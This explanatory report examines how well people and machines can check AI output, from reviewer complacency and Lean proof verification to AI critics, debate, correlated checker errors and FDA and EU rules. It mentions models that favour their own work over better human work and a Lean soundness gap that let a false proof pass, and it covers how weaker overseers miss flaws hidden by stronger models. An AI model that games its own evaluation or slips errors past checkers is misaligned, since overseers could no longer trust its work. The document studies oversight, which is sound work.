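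People can also become more careless when the AI they use is better. In another experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, recruiters with a higher-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and did worse than those whose AI the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

Attention also declines when people watch for something that rarely happens. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 items a day. If one in ten is wrong, she sees 20 errors a day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees one a week, and on most days careful checking achieves nothing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. The number of errors that get past review is

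V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of items, p is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect. With made-up figures, take 100,000 items of which 10 percent are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors. They miss 2,000. If a better machine is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, and its bored reviewers catch 40 percent of errors, they miss 60.

The better machine is still much safer, but reviewers miss 60 errors, three times the 20 they would miss if they still caught 80 percent. If people use the better machine to produce 33 times as much, the number of missed errors returns to about 2,000.

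Time pressure makes matters worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Demand on examiners can also jump. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

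Reviewers can miss even errors that are easy to check for. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two large computer-science conferences contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up, according to research Naito cites. Anyone can look up a reference in about a minute, but a paper may have 50 of them, nearly all real, and the reviewer gains little from finding a fake. Explanations that make each check easier will not help much if people have no reason to check.

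### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave operators with the hardest parts, along with the task of watching the machine, which people do badly. Operators also get less practice, so when the machine fails, they have to take over in an unusual situation with skills they have hardly used for years.

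Research on pilots supports this. Overseers most need to be able to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, and Margondai and colleagues report that automation weakens these skills in pilots while leaving their manual skills largely intact.

The most discussed recent measurement of AI's effect on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. They may have come to depend on the AI, but Margondai and colleagues point out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection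 of advanced growths fell significantly. The study is a reason to measure skill regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI caused a loss.

Research on calculators gives some reassurance. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, replies that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because a calculator cannot build a model or write a proof. Generative AI offers plausible work at every level. Some of that work is quick to check, but checking the rest takes nearly as much skill as producing it, so Osano wants students to learn to do a task before they delegate it. Osano's argument is untested and concerns university mathematics, but it would also apply to a doctor judging an unusual diagnosis. Hospitals could have specialists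 regularly work without the machine, as is the practice in aviation.

Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight. In 2022, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies that required it. According to Margondai and colleagues, Green concluded that people are largely unable to perform the required oversight. The policies can then make flawed systems look legitimate and create a false sense of security.

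The experiments mostly support Green's view of people who review one recommendation after another. But oversight didn't fail under every arrangement, since people with the blue-highlighted mazes rejected every wrong answer. The experiments also show that having a person present is not evidence that anyone checked the output. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers find.

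### Reviewing a rule before anyone uses it

Nearly all of these experiments tested people judging a single case at the moment of use. Someone ratifying a general rule, by contrast, can take a week, try the rule on old cases, ask colleagues, and look for the kinds of case where it would fail. She also isn't shown a machine's answer about a particular patient, so there is less to sway her own judgement.

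Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and suggest that explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model or auditing it. In the apartment experiments, the model's numbers distracted people who were pricing one apartment, but they also showed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. That is how the researchers came up with the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

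Explanations should help reviewers most when checking a rule takes much less work than deriving it. A lung specialist can compare a proposed emphysema rule with what she knows and with a hundred old cases in an afternoon, but deriving the rule herself would take much longer. A readable rule saves her much less work when the evidence needed to check it doesn't exist, as with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model.

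Some of the reasons for failure apply even without time pressure. A false rule can be as plausible as a highlighted sentence in a film review. A specialist who reads 1,000 rules, nearly all of them correct, will probably lose concentration, as people do when they watch a reliable machine. She also can't recognise a bad rule if she has lost touch with the work it describes.

None of these experiments asked specialists to find false rules in a set before the rules were used. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take 100 well-established rules, alter ten so that they are false but believable, and give the set to two groups of specialists. One group would see only the rules, and the other would also see explanations and the cases behind them. The researchers would record how many of the false rules each group found, how many of the 90 true rules it rejected, and how long it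 took.

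## Can machines or organised review do the checking instead?

In mathematics, a machine already does most of the checking. People can accept a theorem whose proof runs to millions of lines without reading the proof, because a small program has checked every step. Nothing this reliable exists for medicine or driving. For such fields, researchers have proposed having AI systems check each other, or organising human review so that each check is more useful.

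### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its kernel is a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a mathematician or guessed by a language model.

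People can therefore rely on a proof without reading it or trusting its author, as long as they trust a few axioms and the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine. They also have to be sure that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted.

The best-known example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents put a simplified version of Wiles's proof into Lean in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 18 working years to read the code.

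Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year project to do the same job. In a post on the Xena blog, *FLT* (2026), he reports that he ran the checks on Anthropic's files himself and that the proof passed. He was already 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the result. He is more excited that machines can now check thousands of pages of published mathematics in days, because he doubts parts of that literature.

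A second project soon gave some support to such doubts. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the classification in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typos and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

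### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks whatever theorem the author gives it, even if a definition has changed the theorem's meaning. The Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023) contains a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Jireh Loreaux, which redefines powers so that every power equals 1. The equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false for all numbers, so the theorem that it has no solutions is trivially true. Loreaux imagined hiding the redefinition somewhere in 500 files. A reader who looked only at the final statement would see nothing wrong.

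Anthropic guarded against this by using a separate program, called a comparator, to confirm that its theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. Many people use Mathlib's definitions of whole numbers and powers, so someone would almost certainly have noticed a mistake in them.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits published a very short false proof that Lean had accepted. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text, a logical definition and faster compiled code. For a slice at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The false proof combined these results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

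The kernel was sound. The false proof worked because it used a shortcut that accepts the compiled code's answer as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by listing the proof's axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anthropic's proof doesn't use the shortcut. It relies on Lean's three standard axioms and, according to the company's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, contains none of the placeholders that Lean allows in place of a missing step.

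Specialists have more to judge in Axiom's theorem than in Fermat's because its statement is much more complicated. It lists two straightforward families of groups, sixteen more difficult families and 26 exceptions, and someone must check that the Lean definition of each is right. If the definition of one family were loose enough to cover every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Checking these definitions is far less work than reading 43.1 million lines, but only someone who knows group theory can do it.

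Sometimes people also have to decide what would count as an answer. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a prize problem that Jaffe and Witten set out for the Clay Mathematics Institute in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. A solution must give a "non-trivial" theory with "axiomatic properties at least as strong as" certain published ones, as quoted in *Beyond Confinement* (Quigg, 2013). The kernel could confirm that OpenAI's theorem followed from its definitions, but people had to judge whether those definitions describe the theory physicists mean and whether the properties are strong enough to meet a standard written in prose.

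A committee of five outside experts was satisfied on both points and accepted the proof in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, which is another thing Lean cannot check.

### The proof on paper and the proof in Lean

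A proof checker can accept a theorem even when the written argument for it is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example, a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into the language of the proof checker Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The user could easily have taken this as confirmation of the original argument.

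Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the result to 10,000 AI agents working under the company's mathematicians. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

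They accept that Lean has confirmed the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anyone who needs only that theorem is unaffected. But a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in other work would be relying on something the kernel never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to the worst case. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general, but programmers can often show that a particular program stops.

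A more practical difficulty is the number of theorems. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems a month after the Navier–Stokes result. These were at different stages of verification, and some have since needed revision or withdrawal. If a specialist needs one day to confirm that a formal statement matches its problem, 700 manuscripts would take nearly three working years. Lean greatly reduces the amount of checking people have to do, but that amount still grows with the number of theorems.

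### Where nobody can write the full specification

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and for most high-stakes systems nobody can write a statement that covers everything the system must do. A car should not hit pedestrians, but its program receives pixels, and no one can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels in a way that covers people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people half hidden behind vans. Engineers can prove that the car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian within 40 metres, but not that the detector reports every pedestrian.

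A proof could show that a prescribing program never recommends penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. This would be valuable because it would cover every combination of rules, including ones no reviewer would think to try. But it wouldn't protect a patient whose allergy is missing from the record, or show that penicillin is the right drug. A proof could also verify that PUFF applies its 110 percent threshold as written, but validating the threshold would still require evidence from patients.

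Partial specifications can still rule out serious errors. A hospital could demand a proof that adding asthma to a patient's record never lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, but only if someone had already thought to check the effect of asthma.

*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) suggests a way to use proof where a field lacks complete foundations. Physicists trust a result called the Seiberg–Witten solution, although nobody has proved it rigorously. Douglas wrote down a short list of physical postulates and had Lean check that the result follows from them. Reviewers can then focus on the postulates. The same method could work for a treatment guideline, with postulates such as "this dose clears the infection in adults", and it would expose unstated assumptions. Each postulate would still need a clinical trial or other evidence to support it.

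### AI critics

Where proof isn't possible, an AI can at least look for mistakes. A critique model reads another system's output and lists apparent mistakes, and a person decides whether each one is real. This can save work because confirming a mistake usually takes less effort than finding it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

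Checking a critic's false complaints can take up all the time the critic saves. In 2025, Son and colleagues tested models on published scientific papers with known serious errors. The best model found 21 percent of the errors, and only about 6 percent of its complaints matched a known error. A reviewer would have had to read about 16 complaints for each match, although some of the unmatched complaints may have been about real errors missing from the researchers' list.

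Models have improved a great deal since then. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, still say that automated checkers miss many serious errors, but two of the three papers they cite for this are from 2025. The mismatched lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof is a more recent test. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI had translated the lemma faithfully. In under three and a half minutes, it found the extra derivative and showed where in the paper and the code a mathematician could confirm it. They had told the model which lemma worried them, so it's unclear whether it would have found the problem by itself. In another case, Trail of Bits came across the bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6 for code review.

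Critics are therefore already useful for finding errors. It's much riskier to approve something because a critic found no errors, since that requires knowing how many errors the critic misses.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a judge to settle questions too hard for her to answer alone. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

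Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 hospital bills add up to $5 million, and a second disputes it. The judge has no time to add up the bills, so she asks the first AI for the total of each half. If the two totals add up to $5 million but the claim is false, at least one of them must be wrong. The second AI picks out a wrong total, and the first AI splits those bills in half again and gives a total for each part. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single bill, which the judge checks.

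Debate between two AIs works if a question breaks down into parts that the judge can settle, and if one debater can find the false part. A dispute about whether a patient needs surgery may depend on many small judgements, none of which the judge can look up. A debater also can't expose an error it doesn't recognise.

Experiments on whether debate helps weaker judges have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested judges on questions about stories. Debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent for weaker models acting as judges. These gains are large, but only the debaters had read the stories, and they could quote from them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate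 again beat answering without help when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when both had the same information.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight results change as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the model it oversees. It rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent. With a gap of that size, overseers succeeded in about 52 percent of debates but in only about 10 percent of attempts to catch a hidden flaw in code. The experiments are games, and the models in them are out of date, so the figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a weaker checker can fail most of the time even when the method is designed to help it.

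### When two checkers miss the same error

A second AI checker helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. The share of errors that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses everything the first misses, 10 percent get past both, and the second adds nothing. If the second misses 60 percent of what the first misses, 6 percent get past both.

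Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help much. Suppose 5 percent of errors are of a type that no current model recognises, and each checker independently misses 5 percent of the rest. One checker misses about 9.8 percent of all errors and two together miss 5.2 percent, but ten together still miss 5 percent. Engineers face the same problem with redundant software.

Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Agreement between two good models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The materials researchers who used two model families also warned about this.

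When a model checks its own work, it is likely to repeat even more of the original errors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can remove random slips, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Self-checking can also be biased. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, graded the results by hand, and found that models sometimes preferred their own output to better human work.

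Scientific publishing already has some of this circularity. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, cites a report that AI generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major AI conference. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, add that automated reviews can be lenient and that authors can manipulate them. If one model writes a paper and a similar model reviews it, the second will probably rate an argument as plausible if the first would.

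A hospital that wants to use two checkers can measure how often they fail together by planting known errors. Suppose it plants 1,000 errors and each checker misses 100. If the checkers fail independently, about 10 errors will get past both. If 60 get past both, the second checker is catching only 40 of the 100 errors that the first misses. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and they can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

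### Knowledge Objects

Liu and colleagues doubt that AI checking will ever be enough in high-stakes fields, because someone who understands a claim must accept responsibility for using it. They want to get more use out of human checking through what they call Knowledge Objects, written records that each state a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and who has checked it.

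One of their invented examples is the claim that sending all of a program's database requests through one shared connection causes faults when the program handles more than 100 requests a second. The claim applies to a particular type of Java program and is based on load tests and reports on 12 past failures. Alice, an engineer, approves it for web services on 15 January 2024. Her colleague Bob later finds an exception to it and adds that to the record, so everyone after him sees both the approval and the exception.

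An AI system would draft these records from its work with people, and experts would review them. This is close to ratification, since a named person accepts a readable claim for a stated use. But approving a record doesn't mean approving the model that wrote it, so the approval protects people only if the system must look up and follow approved records.

Liu and colleagues give three replies to the objection that human approval would become a bottleneck. The replies are more convincing for ordinary office work than for high-stakes systems.

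**Not everything needs the same scrutiny.** On Wikipedia, only about 0.1 percent of articles go through the rigorous review needed for "Featured Article" status. At that rate, people would thoroughly check 38,400 of the 38.4 million entries in GPTKB 2.0, which 20 people could do in a year at an hour per entry. The hard part is choosing the right 0.1 percent. Even a formula for converting pounds to kilograms becomes high-stakes when a program uses it to calculate a dose of chemotherapy. Each entry would therefore need as much scrutiny as the most dangerous decision that depends on it, and for a reactor or an aircraft, most of the knowledge base could need thorough checking.

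**Many people can reuse one approval.** If one senior engineer checks a claim, 99 colleagues don't have to. This saves a lot of work and may also reduce errors, because one careful check can be better than 100 hurried ones. But a mistaken approval spreads further when everyone relies on it. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering an incorrect dosing rule. A careful central reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing the error, and quick local reviewers each have a 40 percent chance. With local review, about 40 hospitals adopt the rule, but the other 60 can warn them. Central review lowers the expected number to 10, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 adopt the rule, leaving none to object. For high-stakes uses, combining central review with independent checks at a few hospitals would be safer.

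**Approval can be gradual.** A record can start as "unvalidated" and collect approvals for particular uses. This is fine for advice about database connections, because an engineer can usually undo a mistake. In medicine, it would be acceptable only if the early stages took place before the system was used to treat anyone, for instance by comparing its recommendations with what doctors did. Otherwise an unapproved claim would be tested on the first patients.

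Liu and colleagues, who don't report an experiment, suggest starting with small trials to test whether systems that use approved records make fewer errors than systems that use unapproved ones.

Errors can also arise after records have been approved, when a program merges them. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar format, described as "a record format, not a guarantee", that stores each claim with its conditions, sources and status. Suppose one record states that a drug is safe for adults at 50 mg, and another that it is safe for people with asthma. A program that merges them might drop the word "adults" and conclude that 50 mg is safe for people with asthma. Even if both original records were correct and approved by a doctor, the merged one could be dangerous for a child with asthma. A merged record should therefore count as unapproved until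 someone checks it.

### Verification debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi define verification debt as the checking people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked idea creates debt once somebody bases another claim or a decision on it, but not while everyone treats it as provisional.

For example, an AI might suggest that people will tolerate a drug at a dose scaled up from mice by body weight. Researchers can discuss this suggestion without harm. But if they use it to calculate the doses for a clinical trial, and then use those doses to decide how many patients they need, both decisions depend on the original guess. If it turns out to be wrong, they have to find and redo both.

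Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of each research project that links its questions, claims, assumptions, sources and tests, and shows who has checked what. Before an important step, such as treating the first patient, the project reaches a "decision gate", where an accountable person must either make sure that the claims behind the step have been checked or explicitly accept that some have not. AI agents could draw up much of the map, but people would have to confirm it.

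The map would be useful because it shows which unchecked claims matter most. But letting people accept debt is a weakness. A manager under pressure could sign for a hundred unchecked claims in a minute, and the signature would show who was to blame without making the step any safer. For high-stakes systems, the rules would have to state which kinds of debt nobody may accept.

Ma's proposal is similar but deals with published papers. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim but writes it all up as continuous prose, so every reviewer has to work out the connections again. Ma wants authors to also publish a "blueprint", a diagram of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that reviewers can check piece by piece. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours to make and saves each of 20 readers an hour, it saves a net ten hours. Those numbers are invented, and Ma has built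 only a prototype, so nobody yet knows how much time blueprints save.

Zong and Zhang want to collect the checking that researchers already do. One person tests a key step in a proof, another runs the code, and a third finds that a comparison was unfair, but most of this never leaves their private notes. A shared public record would attach each check to a specific claim and version of the paper, and would state how deep the check went:

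| Level | What the person did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Noted what the paper is relevant to |
| 1 | Summarised its claims, assumptions and limits |
| 2 | Checked one component, such as a citation or a step in a proof |
| 3 | Audited a substantial part of the proof, method or statistics |
| 4 | Ran the authors' code or inspected their data |
| 5 | Reproduced the results with essentially the same data and method |
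| 6 | Tested the finding with new, independent evidence |
| 7 | Used or extended the result successfully |

The levels prevent a hundred summaries from outweighing a single audit. Reviewers would also record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, which would make their approvals more independent than the endorsements that build up on a Knowledge Object.

Zong and Zhang suggest deciding who should check what with a score that multiplies six factors and divides the result by the expected cost. The factors are the reviewer's competence for the task, the uncertainty of the claim, the consequences if it is wrong, how little attention it has had, the reviewer's independence, and how much the check would add. Suppose an expert from the laboratory that made the claim rates 0.9 for competence and 0.3 for independence, and an outsider rates 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.27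 for the insider and 0.54 for the outsider, so the outsider gets the task if everything else is equal. The formula can therefore favour a somewhat less expert reviewer who is less likely to share the laboratory's mistakes. Zong and Zhang say pilot projects would have to work out how to measure the factors.

Such a system could reduce duplicated work and direct people to important claims that nobody has checked, but it would still depend on people having time for the deeper checks. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and Kong and colleagues report that one AI system can write a complete research paper for about $15. A hospital could see from the public record that a medical claim had reached only level 2, but it would then have to arrange a replication or wait for someone else to do one.

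## What do laws and safety standards require before use?

Hospitals and manufacturers can't decide entirely for themselves how much checking is enough, because laws and technical standards set a minimum. None of the main regimes requires a person to read everything a machine has learned, and they differ in what they ask for instead:

| Regime | What the checkers examine | Who checks | Must anyone understand how the system works? |
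|---|---|---|---|
| US medical software exempt from device rules | The basis for each recommendation | The doctor who uses it | To some extent |
| US medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | A federal agency | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Documents, accuracy, risk controls and arrangements for human oversight | The maker, plus an independent body for products such as medical devices | Users must be able to interpret the output |
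| Conventional aircraft software | Requirements, code and tests | The maker and the aviation authority | Yes |
| European proposals for learned aircraft components | Training data, training process and measured performance | The maker and the aviation authority | Partly |

### The basis for a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from its control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that an exempt program must meet:

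1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

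Transpara, the program in the MASAI trial, would fail the first condition even if doctors could read all its weights, because it analyses mammograms.

The FDA interprets the fourth condition more loosely than its wording, which seems to require an understanding of the program. It recommends that makers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The doctor should also see the relevant facts about her patient, including which data are missing. The method can be machine learning. A doctor can apparently review the basis of a recommendation without reading the learned rule, as long as she knows how developers built and tested the program and which facts influenced its advice. The guidance sets no measure of how faithful the account of those influences must be.

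In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the training to assess the evidence. Even with good performance figures, the program fails the fourth condition for an exemption because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

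The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that a program that gives a single recommendation, such as one specific antibiotic, fails the third condition. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This exception doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the doctor has no time to review the program's output. It can therefore cover a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack, but not one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours.

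### One dosing rule under American law

Suppose a program learns from hospital records that patients over 75 with poor kidney function need half the usual dose of a certain heart drug. The rule is made up, but the guidance suggests how the FDA would treat it in different uses:

| How people use the rule | Likely status | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with time to think sees a ranked list of doses, the rule and the evidence | Exempt | The doctor |
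| The same doctor sees only one dose, with the rule and the evidence, and no other dose would be appropriate | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | The doctor |
| A neural network ranks the doses without showing what influenced it | Device | The FDA |
| A doctor uses the readable rule in an emergency | Device | The FDA |
| The rule also uses a gene variant with no established link to the drug | Device | The FDA |
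| Patients use the rule at home to set their own dose | Device | The FDA |

In the first two cases, a person must be able to review the basis of the advice. In the other four, a trial or other evidence of performance can replace that review. Doctors can read the rule in the gene variant case, but a program that has discovered something new may still need official authorisation, because the FDA expects the information behind exempt advice to have an accepted connection with patient care.

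A serious weakness of the exemption is that nobody has to test the readable version before doctors use it. Suppose the hospitals gave the half dose only to patients whose blood they tested every day, and raised the dose whenever a test showed it was too low. The records would make the half dose look adequate for everyone. The rule also fits what doctors know about kidneys, so it would probably pass their review. A trial that gave the half dose without daily blood tests could reveal the problem. For a rule like this, a hospital should want a trial as well as a readable version, though American law may require only the readable version.

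### Authorising an opaque device

A device can still reach the market even if nobody can read its weights. Its maker usually shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, asks the FDA to classify a new type of device that carries low or moderate risk, or seeks full approval for a high-risk device. The evidence may come from laboratory tests, stored cases or clinical studies. A maker that claims substantial equivalence often doesn't need a trial that follows new patients, so authorisation can rest on much weaker evidence than MASAI provided.

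For many moderate-risk devices, the FDA adds "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order covering software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The order's special controls address risks such as false positives and failure of the algorithm. The maker therefore has specific risks to test for, and the controls don't depend on a doctor understanding how the software recognises a lesion.

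The heart-drug network would suit this approach fairly well. Doctors can measure the drug's concentration in a patient's blood within days, and doses that are too high or too low are common enough to count. A trial of ordinary size would still miss a fatal error that affected one patient in 50,000.

Rules for generative AI are much less settled. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the paper suggests assessing a device's competency with benchmark tests, then confirming the results in clinical use. This approach, a little like licensing a doctor through examinations and supervised practice, again relies on performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and poses 26 questions for public comment. Taylor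 (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that even the FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which it drafted in January 2025, was still unfinished in October 2026.

### Approving updates in advance

A device maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a neural network that developers want to retrain every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how the maker can instead submit a plan for future changes with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022.

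FDA described the three parts of a plan in an earlier version of the guidance. For the heart-drug network, they might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the network once a year on patients from additional hospitals, but will not add new drugs or new kinds of input.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker will test each version on patients whose records it has kept out of training. At least 95 percent of doses must be within 10 percent of the correct one, and no age group may do worse than before. If a version fails, the old one stays in use.
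- **Impact assessment.** More varied data should help patients at new hospitals, but could make doses less accurate for a small group, such as people on dialysis. The maker therefore measures that group separately.

Adding a second drug would fall outside this plan and require a new application. A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically, without a person reviewing each one.

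The FDA has then ratified a procedure for accepting knowledge the system hasn't learned yet. This is a sensible approach, because every retraining weakens the system's earlier record and each version needs a new one. Its value depends on the protocol, since a version that harms patients on dialysis could pass every year if the protocol doesn't measure them separately.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsafe version passes the test by luck. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the maker tests 20 of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new test patients for each one.

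### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in products that already need independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed most of the requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

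**Article 13**, on transparency, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, and any changes the maker has planned. They must also cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A neural network whose internal workings nobody understands could therefore comply if its maker documented it well and users could tell what its outputs meant.

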